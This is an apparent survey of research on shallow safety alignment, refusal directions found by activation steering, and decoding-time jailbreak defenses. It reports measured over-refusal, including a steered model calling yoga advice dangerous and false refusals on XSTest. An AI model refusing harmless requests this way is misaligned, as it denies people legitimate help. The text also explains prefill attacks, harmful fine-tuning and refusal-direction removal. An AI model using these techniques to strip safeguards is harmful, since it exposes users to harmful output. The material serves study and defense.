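The formula is symmetric, but the models it acts on are not. The log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens:

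log(aligned(y) / base(y)) = Σ log(aligned(yₜ given the text so far) / base(yₜ given the text so far))

The KL divergence at a position is the average of that position's term over the tokens the aligned model might choose, so measuring it at each position shows where in an answer the safety training had its effect.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the aligned and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model, then compared the two versions' predictions at each token of those answers. The predictions differed much more at the first few tokens than later. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

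Other teams have found the same pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bach and colleagues measured a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of an answer, which then fell to about 0.5. Zhao, Yang and colleagues compared aligned Llama 2 models with a version fine-tuned to answer harmful questions, and again the divergence fell as the answer went on. More than half of the ten most likely tokens were the same in the safe and unsafe models, and the overlap grew as the answer got longer.

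A simple test shows how much a response depends on its opening words. The aligned Llama 2 model began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues put such openings at the start of the *base* models' answers and had GPT-4 judge what followed.

| Opening | Harmful answers, Llama 2 base | Harmful answers, Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
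| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A model trained only to continue text can already complete a refusal once one has been started. Safety training can therefore make the model appear safe by changing little more than the first few words of its responses.

### Why safety training stays near the surface

Qi and colleagues blame the training examples, because the people who write them do not start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning, which scores what the model itself writes, has the same gap. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

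Their extreme case is a model that gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 but, once that token is there, continues the answer with probability 1. The whole answer has a probability of 0 × 1 = 0, which looks perfect in training, but forcing that one token is enough to produce the rest of the harmful text.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. When training raises a token's probability p, it pushes up the token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, then 1 − p is 0.95. A later word that follows naturally from "I cannot" might already have a probability of 0.9, so 1 − p is only 0.1.

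They also prove a general version. If the base model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε after some point, the gradient of its probabilities there is less than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the logits. With an ε of 0.02, the bound is a fifth of C. But the proof requires probabilities near 1, and in the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities leveled off at around 0.5. At that level, the bound rules out nothing. The measurements do support the general idea, since the probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions for both refusals and harmful answers.

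### What an attacker gains

The safe and unsafe small models differ mostly at the start of an answer, so an attacker has to overcome the large model's safety training only briefly. In experiments by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, the two small models agreed more and more as the answer grew, so the steering faded by itself and the large model continued the answer from its own knowledge. This helps explain why a small model can misdirect a much larger one.

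The same weakness explains several attacks that use no formula. In one, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, called a *prefill*, and the model continues from there. In tests by Qi and colleagues, harmful prefills raised the attack success rate on aligned models from near zero to more than 50%. Many automated searches for jailbreak prompts try only to get an agreeable opening, which is easier than getting a complete harmful answer. Even ordinary random sampling sometimes produces an answer other than a refusal, so repeated tries can be enough.

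Fine-tuning attacks also fit the pattern. When Qi and colleagues trained an aligned Llama 2 model on harmful examples, a handful of steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens of the model's responses.

### Training a deeper refusal

To supply the missing examples, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 "safety recovery examples", in which a harmful request is followed by the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. The harmful beginning was left out half the time and was otherwise up to 100 tokens long. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on these examples and, to preserve its everyday behavior, on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers.

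| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prefills of several lengths | 42% to 57% | 3% to 5% |
| Optimized prompt suffix, two test sets | 37% and 66% | 18% and 19% |
| Varied sampling settings, two test sets | 55% and 84% | 11% and 1% |

The divergence from the base model also became much larger at later tokens. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge hardly changed. The retrained model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. The paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

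Prateek Mittal, one of its authors, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary for more robust defenses but not sufficient.

Later tests support him. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tried much longer harmful prefills on models with this kind of training. At 500 tokens, these models still refused about 40% of the time, while ordinary aligned models almost never refused. The training therefore made the models fail later in the answer but did not prevent the failure. Its effect was also fragile in Gemma 2 9B, where a short round of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut refusals from 90% to 10%. This may depend on the model, since Qi and colleagues had found their Llama model slightly more durable under such fine-tuning than the original.

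The evidence on over-refusal is mixed too. Zhang and colleagues report that deeper training often led models to reject harmless requests at double-digit rates. But Gemma 2's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell slightly from 14.0% to 12.8%.

How well such training works depends on the method and the model. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) finds that recovery examples help under each training method it compares, but help less under direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Bach and colleagues used the aligned-to-base gap to find undertrained tokens and suppress them through further training. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama 2 7B, about as low as with recovery examples. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it fell only from 85.9% to 44.3%.

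Two newer methods make refusals deeper without relying on recovery examples alone. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages, and suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety. The trained models diverge strongly from the base model throughout answers to harmful requests, but only slightly on general ones.

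Depth may be the wrong goal, though. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage well into a refusal could still turn the model back toward a harmful answer. They conclude that models must learn to recover from such insertions however long they have been refusing. After their first attempt at such training, models were more resistant to inserted text and held up reasonably well against several common jailbreaks.

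*ShallowDefend* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach and keeps the decision early. The model first writes a short assessment of the conversation, then commits to a decision, then replies. Its divergence from a version without the safety training peaks near the decision instead of at the opening words, so forcing an agreeable opening is no longer enough to make the reply unsafe. However, overwriting the decision still makes the reply safer or less safe, so the sensitive point still exists, though it has moved and is harder to reach.

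So far no training method seems to consistently block attacks while still letting models answer harmless requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. ORPO, a preference-based method, kept attack success at or below 3.8% on one set of harmful requests, but the models refused about a third of the harmless requests in XSTest. After training on written reasoning, 4.3% to 7.9% of attacks succeeded, and refusals of harmless requests ranged from 0.8% on Gemma 2 to 42.8% on Llama 3.1, so the choice of base model mattered as much as the method.

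### What a defender gains

If a few tokens determine whether a model refuses, a defender can also concentrate on those tokens. Steering the first 5 tokens of a 500-token answer requires running the extra models for only 1% of the tokens. SafeDecoding, a decoding defense, steers only the first few tokens in this way.

Constraining mainly the first few tokens also works as a defense in fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues changed the training objective to keep the probabilities of a model's first five tokens close to their original values, while leaving later tokens almost unconstrained. After Llama 2 was trained on harmful examples this way, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. The models still learned harmless tasks about as well in most cases, though Llama 2 lost some accuracy in mathematics. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could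 adopt this objective, because it controls the training. The objective does not protect against someone who trains a downloaded copy with the ordinary one.

Protecting only the opening of an answer leaves a gap if an attacker can write into the rest of it. Zhang and colleagues close much of this gap by creating a new opening at regular intervals. The program pauses the answer, inserts the marker that normally begins the model's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 test tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program stops the answer. Otherwise it discards them and continues. Safety training has tied refusals closely to that marker, so the model's habit of refusing at the start of a turn also helps in the middle of a long text.

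The method needs no training. With a check every 100 tokens, it adds at most a fifth to the number of tokens the model writes. It raised refusal rates above 95% for most of the well-aligned models tested, even after long harmful prefills. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused less than a quarter of the time after a 100-token prefill without the checks, but more than 95% of the time after a 500-token prefill with them. Gemma 2 reached only 79% to 94%, depending on the test set, and models with weak refusals to begin with gain less.

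A few harmful tokens can still appear before a check stops the answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for services where the operator controls generation and users cannot remove the checks.

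## How does activation steering work, and what does it do to refusals?

Activation steering changes a model's activations, which are computed before the logits that guided decoding changes. It uses a direction, a vector that represents a quality such as politeness or refusal, and needs no second model or classifier during generation.

Activation steering works only to the extent that the *linear representation hypothesis* is true. According to this hypothesis, a model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. If so, moving an activation along one of these directions should strengthen or weaken the corresponding concept and leave most others unchanged.

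### Finding a direction

The usual way to find a direction is the *difference of means*. A program runs the model on two sets of prompts, one with the quality and one without it, and records the activation h for each prompt at the same layer. Subtracting the averages gives the steering vector:

v = (average h with the quality) − (average h without it)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (5, 1) and (7, 3), and two harmless ones produce (1, 2) and (3, 2). The averages are (6, 2) and (2, 2), so v is (4, 0). Dividing v by its length gives the direction r = (1, 0). The harmful requests differ from each other in the second number, but averaging removes that difference.

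Any consistent difference between the two sets ends up in the vector, even if it is unrelated to the quality. If the harmful requests were all longer, v would partly represent length. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 version that compared one pair of prompts. Averaging over many prompts removes accidental differences but not systematic ones.

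### Adding, removing and capping

The *projection* of an activation h onto r measures how much of the direction r the activation contains. It equals h · r, which multiplies the matching numbers in h and r and adds the results. For h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), that is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Activation steering changes the projection in one of three ways.

| Operation | Formula | (3, 4) becomes | (6, 4) becomes |
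|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 2 | h + 2r | (5, 4) | (8, 4) |
| Removal | h − (h · r)r | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Capping with a floor of 4 | h − min(h · r − 4, 0)r | (4, 4) | (6, 4) |

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, so the difference between the two examples remains available to the rest of the model. Removal sets every projection to zero, which erases that difference. Capping with a floor raises the projections below the floor and leaves the others unchanged. For (3, 4), the minimum in the formula is 3 − 4 = −1, and subtracting −1 times r adds 1 to the first number. For (6, 4), the minimum is 0, so the activation stays the same. Replacing min with max turns the floor into a ceiling.

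*The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduced capping, the newest of the three methods, as a defense against users who talk a model into playing a harmful character. The direction is the model's average activation when it answers as its usual self, minus its average when it plays other roles. The floor is the 25th percentile of the projections in a large collection of such answers, which is about where the model's usual self lies. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so the method caps several neighboring layers.

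Capping needs a calibrated floor, and a floor calibrated for one use may not work for others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal activations in some language lie below the English floor, capping will change its answers even when nothing is wrong.

### A single direction for refusal

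In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used the difference of means to turn refusals off and on in 13 open chat models. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate vectors from harmful and harmless requests and kept the one that controlled refusals best without otherwise changing the model much.

Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, a steered Gemma model replied that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and a safety classifier rated many of the resulting answers unsafe. Both interventions required full access to the model's internal computation.

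Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their experiments show that this direction strongly controls refusal, but not that it is the only one that does or that it affects nothing else. Removing it also lowered the models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also found a refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba, which, unlike most language models, does not use attention, but describes it as one dominant axis among several.

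### Cones and kinds of refusal

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) trains refusal directions instead of computing them by averaging activations. The procedure adjusts a vector until adding it causes refusals and removing it prevents them, with a penalty for any change to answers on harmless requests. The trained directions controlled refusals about as well as the difference of means or better, with fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference of means cut the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the trained direction cut it only to 56.7, so the difference of means evidently contained more than refusal.

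Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of refusal directions. Suppose two perpendicular directions each control refusal, and so does every mixture of them with positive amounts of both. These mixtures form a two-dimensional *cone*. The team found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though more of the sampled directions had only a weak effect as the number of dimensions grew. Larger models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations also have more dimensions. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 has 5,120-dimensional activations, compared with 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5-billion version.

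Removing one direction from a model's activations can affect another, even if the two are perpendicular. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) gives (0, 4), which leaves the second number unchanged at that layer. But the next layers compute from the altered activation and may change the second number too. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

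Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, which two directions pass only if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed. Each further direction had a weaker effect, but removing several together suppressed refusals more than removing one. Some prompts could also suppress one of these directions, so its influence was not just a product of editing activations. All the directions were trained on the same example answers, which may have kept the search from finding mechanisms that differ more.

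Models refuse dangerous requests, but also requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 such categories and compared the directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees.

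The directions had nearly the same effect when added. The test used 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered models refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma 2 9B refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Steering this strong would hide most differences between directions, but the two rates also rose together at lower strengths. Results for two other models of similar size were much the same, though the direction for incomplete requests barely changed how often Qwen 7B refused.

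The wording did differ. Depending on the direction, a model explained that it was not human, expressed confusion, disapproved of the request or warned about the law. To find out why, Joad and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a small core of features common to all kinds of refusal and a long tail of features tied to particular topics or styles.

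Consistent with this, removing a direction computed from one kind of refusal usually eliminated only a minority of refusals in a mixed test, while removing one computed from all 11 kinds eliminated 70% to 87%. Adding the vector therefore gives a defender only crude control, because it makes the model more cautious but no better at recognizing what deserves caution.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

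Models may represent the harmfulness of a request along a different direction from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the end of the complete prompt, after the special tokens that mark where the request ends. Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether it was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model would refuse, even when refusing was wrong.

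The team took a harmfulness direction from the first position. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, just as adding the refusal direction did. To distinguish the two directions' effects, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, an unsteered model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

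This is good evidence that the first direction affects the model's judgment of harm, but weaker evidence that the second does not. In the comments on the team's blog post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The team replied that the refusal direction mostly elicits words associated with refusal, and "No" is such a word. The direction could therefore have kept the answer at "No" regardless of its effect on the model's judgment.

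Other studies support a separation between harm and refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. In *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), three models refused harmful requests much less often in languages with less training data. Yet in all but the languages with the least training data, a probe given one harmful and one harmless request would score the harmful one higher at least 85% of the time. The models represented harmfulness, but too little of that information reached the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

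The gap between the harmfulness and refusal signals also helps explain other failures. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) tries to close the gap with a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together.

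However, harmfulness is hard to measure this way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, the last token of the request accounted for the readings along the harm direction. A direction taken from that position can therefore reflect how a request ends instead of whether it is harmful. Comparing only requests with the same last token made the harm readings about as consistent between similar models as the refusal readings.

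### From activations to logits

To compute the logits, a model multiplies its final activation by a matrix W that has one row for each token. Ignoring one complication for now, adding a vector at the last layer gives

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The first term is the original logits. The second does not depend on the prompt, so steering adds a fixed bonus or penalty s(z) to each token z, multiplied by the strength α. After softmax, the probability of the token is proportional to

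p(z) exp(α s(z))

This is the common formula of guided decoding, with s(z) as the reward. A steering vector applies the same list of rewards at every step, whereas a classifier or a second model can adjust its rewards to the text so far.

Suppose the row for *Sorry* is (1, 0), the row for *Sure* is (0, 1) and no other tokens exist. The activation (3, 4) then gives a logit of 3 for *Sorry* and 4 for *Sure*, and each operation affects the probability of *Sorry* differently.

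| Operation | Activation | Probability of *Sorry* |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 27% |
| Adding 2 | (5, 4) | 73% |
| Removal | (0, 4) | 2% |
| Floor of 4 | (4, 4) | 50% |

With three or more tokens, strong steering can eventually lower the probability of words it was meant to promote. Suppose *Sorry*, *Unfortunately* and *Sure* start with probabilities of 5%, 15% and 80% and have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At steering strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the probability of *Unfortunately* is 15%, 26%, 24% and 13%. It eventually falls because *Sorry* has a higher reward and gains probability faster.

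Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in a simplified model, most tokens follow such a curve and only those with the highest reward keep rising. They observed the same pattern in eleven real language models. They also show that for small strengths, the damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text grows with the square of the strength, so halving the strength cuts the damage to about a quarter, which favors gentle steering.

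A real model, however, rescales the activation to a standard size before multiplying by W, a step called *normalization*. If that size were a length of 5, the activation (3, 4) would stay the same, but (5, 4) would shrink to about (3.9, 3.1). *Sorry* would then lead *Sure* by 0.8 instead of 1. Adding 100 instead of 2 would give almost exactly (5, 0) after rescaling, as it would for any other starting activation of similar size. At extreme strengths, the vector therefore determines the model's output regardless of the prompt.

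Steering usually happens in an earlier layer, where the link to the logits is less direct. The added vector carries through to the end because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. But the change also alters what the layers in between output, in ways that don't follow a simple formula, so simple arithmetic on logits describes only part of the effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of vectors trained to improve reasoning, found that steering Llama 3.1 8B at most of the earlier layers produced similar average shifts at the end of the model, while steering at the last layer produced a clearly different one.

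Even so, each added unit of steering strength often changes the log-odds by roughly the same amount. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives this relationship by assuming that concepts have nearly perpendicular directions and that the model reads each concept along its own direction. In *Why Steering Works* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues tested the relationship on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using concepts such as power-seeking. The log-odds of answers that expressed the concept rose roughly linearly at low strengths, then leveled off. The models were best at producing sensible answers of any kind when the strength was near zero.

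### From activations to weights

Some weight changes have exactly the same effect as activation steering. Xu and colleagues start from a layer's basic calculation, Wh + b, where h is the input, W is the layer's weight matrix, and b is a fixed vector called the *bias*. Adding a steering vector v with strength m gives Wh + (b + mv), which is the same as changing the bias from b to b + mv. Removal also has an exact equivalent. Arditi and colleagues show that editing the weight matrices can permanently prevent a model from producing the refusal direction. No change to W and b is equivalent to capping, because capping changes some activations and not others.

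Fine-tuning is more flexible because it usually changes W too. A change ΔW alters the result by ΔW · h, which depends on the input. For example, it could increase the first number by half, adding 1.5 to the 3 in (3, 4) and 3 to the 6 in (6, 4), whereas a steering vector would add the same amount to both. Yet when Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors and two forms of fine-tuning, the resulting curves had very similar shapes.

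*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how far steering can imitate fine-tuning. Its equivalence between the two is *first-order*, meaning it replaces curves with straight lines and works best for small changes. For example, 1 + 2x approximates (1 + x)² with an error of 0.0001 when x is 0.01, but gives 3 instead of 4 when x is 1.

Adila and colleagues compare small changes to the input of a layer's neural network with small changes to that network's weights. The two have matching effects except for one term, which comes from the network's final matrix. Steering the network's output can supply that term. Steering the whole layer's output works better, because it also covers the attention step and the original input that the layer carries forward.

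The team tested this with small trained modules at every layer, which calculate a different shift for each activation. On six tests of reasoning and reading, their average accuracy was within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with at most 0.04% as many parameters as the model. A single fixed vector per layer did somewhat worse in most cases, so the equivalence doesn't mean that one refusal vector can reproduce safety training.

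Even the trained modules cannot copy every weight change. In a simplified layer, the output is x + F(x), where x is the input carried forward and F(x) is what the network adds. Fine-tuning the network's last matrix can turn this into x + 3F(x), but it cannot change the first x. Steering after the layer can turn it into 2x + 2F(x), but it can only act on the sum, not on each term separately. Producing 2x + 3F(x) requires both methods.

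Adila and colleagues warn that the equivalence between steering and fine-tuning may not hold for large changes, and suppressing refusals or forcing them on every request may well require a large change. Their experiments measured accuracy and the quality of ordinary answers but not refusals, so a steered model that matches a fine-tuned one on those tests could still refuse different requests.

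## How much protection do defenses at decoding time give?

Researchers have built defenses against jailbreaks by steering probabilities and by steering activations. The best of these stop about 95% of attacks in their developers' own tests. Other teams got much worse results when they tested the oldest defense, and nearly all the evidence comes from tests against attack methods older than the defenses.

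### Favoring refusals in the first two tokens

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *SafeDecoding* that when a jailbreak makes *Sure* the most likely first word, words such as *Sorry* usually remain among the top candidates. Raising the probability of those words can therefore restore the refusal.

The push comes from a second model, the expert. To make it, the team gave the original model 36 harmful requests, kept only its clear refusals, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. During generation, the program goes down both models' lists of likely tokens until at least five tokens appear on both. It scores only those tokens, by the rule

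score(v) = p(v) + α(p′(v) − p(v))

where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α is 3. Suppose a jailbroken model gives *Sure* a probability of 0.8 and *Sorry* 0.1, while the expert gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The scores are 0.2 for *Sure* and 0.7 for *Sorry*, so *Sorry* wins even though both models prefer *Sure*.

Unlike the common formula for guided decoding, which multiplies probabilities, this rule adds to them, so it could select a token to which the original model gives almost no probability. Requiring tokens to rank high in both models guards against this. The program applies the rule only to the first two tokens, partly because steering the whole answer could make the model too cautious.

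On Vicuna 7B, an open model with weak safety training, SafeDecoding cut the success rate of one automated attack from 100% to 4%. The average over six attacks fell from 83% to 4%. On Llama 2 7B, which already resisted most of the attacks, the highest success rate of any attack fell from 32% to 4%. Generation took 3% to 7% longer, and scores on a test of general helpfulness fell by 1% on Vicuna and 5% on Llama 2.

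The judge behind these rates only checked for refusal phrases, so it counted any answer that began with an apology as safe, regardless of what followed. In 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then complied. However, GPT-4 also rated the answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. For the attack that had always succeeded, the average rating fell from 4.7 to 1.1, so most of the improvement on Vicuna seems real.

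SafeDecoding's protection did not carry over to harmful prefills, which Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) tested on Llama 2 7B in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*. About a third of the attacks succeeded with or without the defense. The defense also raised refusals of the harmless requests in XSTest from 20.0% to 28.4%.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeDecoding on two newer models with seven attacks, five of which the original study had not used. Average attack success fell only from 69% to 67% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 88% to 81% on Mistral 7B. The team had to train its own expert models, which may explain part of the difference from the original results. But SafeDecoding can only amplify disagreement between the original model and the expert, and the two may disagree little if a disguised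 request that fools the original model also fools an expert trained on a few dozen requests.

### Borrowing a deeper refusal from a small model

Wang and colleagues designed a defense, SSD, to stop prefills. They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues, so that it could stop partway through a harmful answer. SSD transfers this ability to a larger model without retraining it.

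TinyLlama also speeds up generation through *speculative sampling*. It drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. If the large model rejects a token, the program discards the draft from that token onward.

Using TinyLlama as the expert in SafeDecoding's rule did not work well because TinyLlama is poor at mathematics, and a push strong enough to transfer its refusals also transferred its mistakes. SSD therefore adjusts the strength of the push according to how often the models agree. After every seven tokens, it computes the *match ratio*, the share of those tokens that TinyLlama drafted and the combined model accepted.

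Both models tend to help with a harmless request, so the ratio is high and the program steers gently. It falls back on the large model's own candidates when TinyLlama ranks the best of them too low. A low ratio suggests that TinyLlama is refusing while the large model complies, so the program steers harder and considers the top tokens of either model.

The table gives attack success rates for harmful prefills of 10 to 40 tokens.

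| Model | No defense | SSD | Large model itself trained for deep refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33% to 35% | 4% to 10% | 1% to 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 25% to 32% | 3% to 8% | Not reported |
| Vicuna 7B | 66% to 69% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 27% |

Refusals on XSTest rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%, and each token took 8% to 29% less time than without the defense. The main drawback was in mathematics, where Llama 2 13B's score on school problems fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. On Vicuna, SSD was slightly worse than SafeDecoding against other jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because TinyLlama and Vicuna write too differently. If so, a low match ratio can reflect a difference in style rather than danger.

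### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Jailbroken models sometimes end a harmful answer with a warning that it is illegal. Zhao and colleagues concluded that information about harm remains in the model's probabilities even after the attack succeeds. Their defense, SafeProbing, checks for this information at a random 20% of the tokens. At each check, the program temporarily adds the words "Note that this is" and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". It does this by averaging the negative logarithms of those tokens' probabilities. If the average falls below 2, meaning a typical probability above about 14% per token, the program stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal.

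Checking an answer during generation can catch harmful content that a check at the end misses. In one harmful answer, the score was 4.37 after the introduction, fell to between 0.07 and 0.23 at the checks among the harmful steps, and rose to 5.29 after a reassuring final paragraph, so a single check at the end would have let the answer through. Against one attack on Qwen 2.5, checking only finished answers raised the share of safe outcomes from 27% to 29%, while checking during generation raised it to 96%.

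In SafeProbing, the original model writes the answer, but the checks run on a copy fine-tuned with about a thousand examples to separate harmful from harmless text more clearly. With this copy, average attack success fell from 69% to 5% on Qwen 2.5 and from 88% to 2% on Mistral. SafeProbing also blocked 18 of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest on Qwen and 11 on Mistral.

The defense made generation take 48% longer. Checking only 5% of the tokens reduced the delay to 12% and still kept 82% to 93% of Qwen's responses safe under three of the attacks. Protection varied by model, and on Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GLM-4, one attack still succeeded on 25% to 39% of requests.

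TrajGuard reads activations instead. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, found that a disguised harmful prompt produces activations close to those of harmless prompts, but that the activations drift toward a harmful region as the model writes the answer. A disguise can hide what the user wants, but a useful answer has to spell it out. The defense works as follows:

1. In advance, the developer records activations for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions at eight layers, and computes the center and spread of each group.
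2. For every new token, the program measures the distance from its activation to both centers, adjusted for the spread of each group. The risk score is the distance to the harmless center minus the distance to the harmful one. Distances of 9 and 4 give a score of 5.
3. The program smooths the scores over recent tokens and averages them across layers.
4. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses. The program then prompts the model itself to classify the answer so far as safe or unsafe. A verdict of "unsafe" ends the answer, while "safe" resets the score and lets the model continue.

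In tests on four models with 12 attacks, TrajGuard cut the average attack success rate from 52–75% to 2–10%. Requests written in code were among the hardest to stop and still succeeded 10–19% of the time. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted one as a success only if it got the highest of five harm ratings, so all these figures would be higher under a broader definition.

The defense raised Vicuna's refusals on XSTest by only 1.5 percentage points, from an already high 37%, and added 5.2 milliseconds per token. It typically stopped an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but in the slowest case it took 86 on average. A service that displays text as the model writes it would already have shown those tokens to the user.

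Without the model's final check, refusals of harmless requests rose by 18.4 points instead of 1.0, because unusual activations are not always a sign of harm. When a single high score was enough to trigger the check, attack success on Vicuna fell to 2%, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 8.9 points. Requiring five high scores in a row kept the rise to 0.8 points but let 10% of attacks through.

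### Why pushing every request toward refusal backfires

In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) steer activations on every request, without a detector. They record activations for harmful and harmless requests and find the direction in which the activations vary most, which mainly separates the two groups. They keep only the largest 5% of the numbers in this direction, or about 205 in a vector of 4,096, and set the rest to zero. They add the result to the activation at the last token of the prompt.

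The smaller vector worked about as well against attacks as the full one. At high strengths, the full vector made ordinary answers much worse, while the smaller one did less damage.

The benefit varied widely between models. The average success rate across ten attacks fell from 31.1% to 0.6% on Llama 3 8B and from 38.6% to zero on Llama 3 70B, but only from 36.9% to 22.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.5% to 21.9% on Gemma 2 9B. The method also reduced attack success from 35.8% to 16.4% on a version of Gemma that already had deep refusal training.

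On ordinary requests, the steered models won 47% to 54% of comparisons with the undefended ones, where 50% means no difference. This is reassuring for everyday use, but it provides little evidence about harmless requests that sound dangerous. Shen and colleagues found that the activations of disguised attacks lie between those of harmless and openly harmful requests. The activations of harmless requests on sensitive subjects may well lie there too.

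Suppose steering adds 4 to the log-odds of refusal on every request.

| Request | Log-odds before | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 3 | 95% | 99.9% |
| Harmful but disguised | −2 | 12% | 88% |
| Harmless but alarming | −2 | 12% | 88% |
| Harmless and ordinary | −7 | 0.1% | 5% |

The disguised attack and the alarming but harmless request start with the same log-odds, so no uniform push can stop one without stopping the other. In experiments by Joad and colleagues, refusals of harmful and harmless requests also rose together. Even the last row is a serious problem for a public service, because most requests to such a service are harmless and ordinary.

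As in guided decoding, reversing the sign of the push turns the defense into an attack, which Shen and colleagues confirmed in their tests.

### Steering only when a detector fires

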